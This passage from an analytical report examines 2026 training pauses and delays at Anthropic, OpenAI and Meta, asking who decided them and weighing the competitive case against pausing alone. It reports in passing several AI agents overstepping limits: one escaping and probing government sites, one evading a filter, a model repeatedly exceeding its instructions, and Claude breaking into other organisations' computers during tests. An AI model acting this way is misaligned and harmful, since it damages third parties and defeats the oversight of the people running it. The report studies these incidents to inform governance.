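The commercial cost of the pause is hard to find in the company's results. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes this to a series of models that users disliked, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, and a strong rival in Astra. Some people also blamed the season. Mowshowitz does not mention the pause, and a few weeks of lost training would in any case affect later models more than those on sale that summer.

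Meta's delay is the least documented. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it on September 15, three days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited safety and security concerns while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The delay helped his argument by suggesting that companies could be trusted to decide for themselves, which is a reason to want more detail about it. But it is clearer who had the power to decide at Meta, since Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds most of the votes.

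| Decision | Who made it public | Who is on record as deciding | What came before | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February | Anthropic | Nobody named; its rules require the board's approval | Unclear thresholds and little regulation | Some supporters' trust |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | OpenAI | Nobody named | Hugging Face attack; possible Critical rating | Two weeks of training; a large run held until August 28 |
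| Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments, summer | Anthropic | Nobody named | Breaches of three organisations | Several weeks of that training |
| Meta delays a Muse model, by mid-September | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody named | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Unknown |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use, September | OpenAI | Nobody named | An agent's escape; probes of government sites | Unknown |
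| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The Wall Street Journal | Nobody named | Internal tests | The planned October release |

### What the silence about boards, staff and investors means

No public evidence shows that a board, employees or an investor caused any of the five pauses and delays. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their three pauses as company decisions, without saying who made them. Under the two companies' procedures, management on its own could have ordered those pauses and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Zuckerberg could have delayed Meta's model himself. The simplest reading is that management made all five decisions.

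This is weak evidence, because boards deliberate in private. The SSC's two earlier requests for delays became public only through a lawsuit. A committee can also influence a decision without giving an order. If Altman expected the SSC to halt GPT-6.1 Astra once it saw the test results, he had good reason to shelve the model first, and the minutes would not show why.

On the other hand, OpenAI had a motive to mention the committee. It was under investigation in California, and an independent body that had stepped in to stop dangerous training would have helped its defence. It did announce that the SSC would oversee the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Its silence about the committee's role in the September pause is therefore weak evidence that the committee wasn't involved. If an observer initially saw a 50% chance that the committee had pushed for the pause, and thought OpenAI would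 have publicised that role 40% of the time, the silence should lower her estimate to about 38%.

Paul Christiano joined the SSC on September 9, eleven days before the escape that led to the second pause. In his statement, he had listed "slowing development as necessary" among the things a developer can do without waiting for others. There is no evidence beyond the dates that he influenced the decision to pause.

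No employee letter or threat to resign demanded any of these pauses, and *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to act, not the companies. Employees presumably influenced the pauses by doing their jobs, noticing that an agent had evaded the filter and that GPT-6.1 Astra kept exceeding its instructions. That influence depends on managers listening, as the ignored warnings before the Hugging Face attack show.

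Investors could have pressed for caution or for speed in private calls that nobody will ever publish. The dates give no hint of either.

### Why companies that will not slow down alone still paused alone

Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to following its own recommendations for the industry by itself. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus, except that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It also tells investors there that it will lose to those rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves.

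Anthropic says that pausing alone "could" leave the world less safe. This is true, but whether it would depends on how much the pause increases the danger from rivals. Suppose a three-month pause would cut the chance of Anthropic's next model causing a disaster from 2% to 1%, while a rival's model carries a 2% risk. Without the pause, the combined risk is about 4%. During the pause, customers and researchers may move to the rival, which would then grow faster and become more dangerous. The pause still makes the world safer, despite Anthropic's losses, if the rival's risk rises by less than one percentage point. A rise to 2.5% would bring the combined risk down to about 3.5%, while a rise to 3.5% would bring it up to about 4.5%. A board should ask for an estimate of this rise before accepting Anthropic's claim as a reason to go ahead.

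How much a company achieves by pausing alone also depends on the danger. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, withholding Claude protects few people. But if Claude is breaking into other companies' computers during its own tests, stopping those tests prevents the break-ins whatever OpenAI does. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were of this second kind. They were also short, and the companies risked lawsuits and lost customers if their agents attacked someone else. A company can therefore refuse to slow down alone and still pause alone to fix a fault in its own systems. The 2026 pauses are good evidence that companies will pause to fix such faults, but they provide little evidence about whether any company would give up months of progress because AI in general was becoming too dangerous.

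Anthropic has kept some promises to delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Claude was leading only about a quarter of the company's research in August, so the promises probably did not yet apply. Once a model is that capable, Anthropic will delay in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. It will then wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
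- It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

That leaves out the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but has not promised to.

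OpenAI's framework deals with careless rivals differently. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but one company's lapse could still lower the standard at another.

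Competition limits directors and trustees as well as managers. The SSC considers only OpenAI's mission when it rules on safety, and Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so neither has to care about lost profit. But the claim that a pause would let a more reckless developer take the lead is an argument about safety, so it may persuade the very people these structures protect from investors. Christiano partly accepts this argument. He thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, but that developers still have "a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation".

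A decision that rests on this argument is the only one that Anthropic's management cannot make alone. In the risk report, the company would have to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how that comparison affected the decision, and describe what it had done to get governments to act. The directors and trustees would then have to vote, and the trustees could ask for an outside review first. Nothing public shows that such a vote has taken place.
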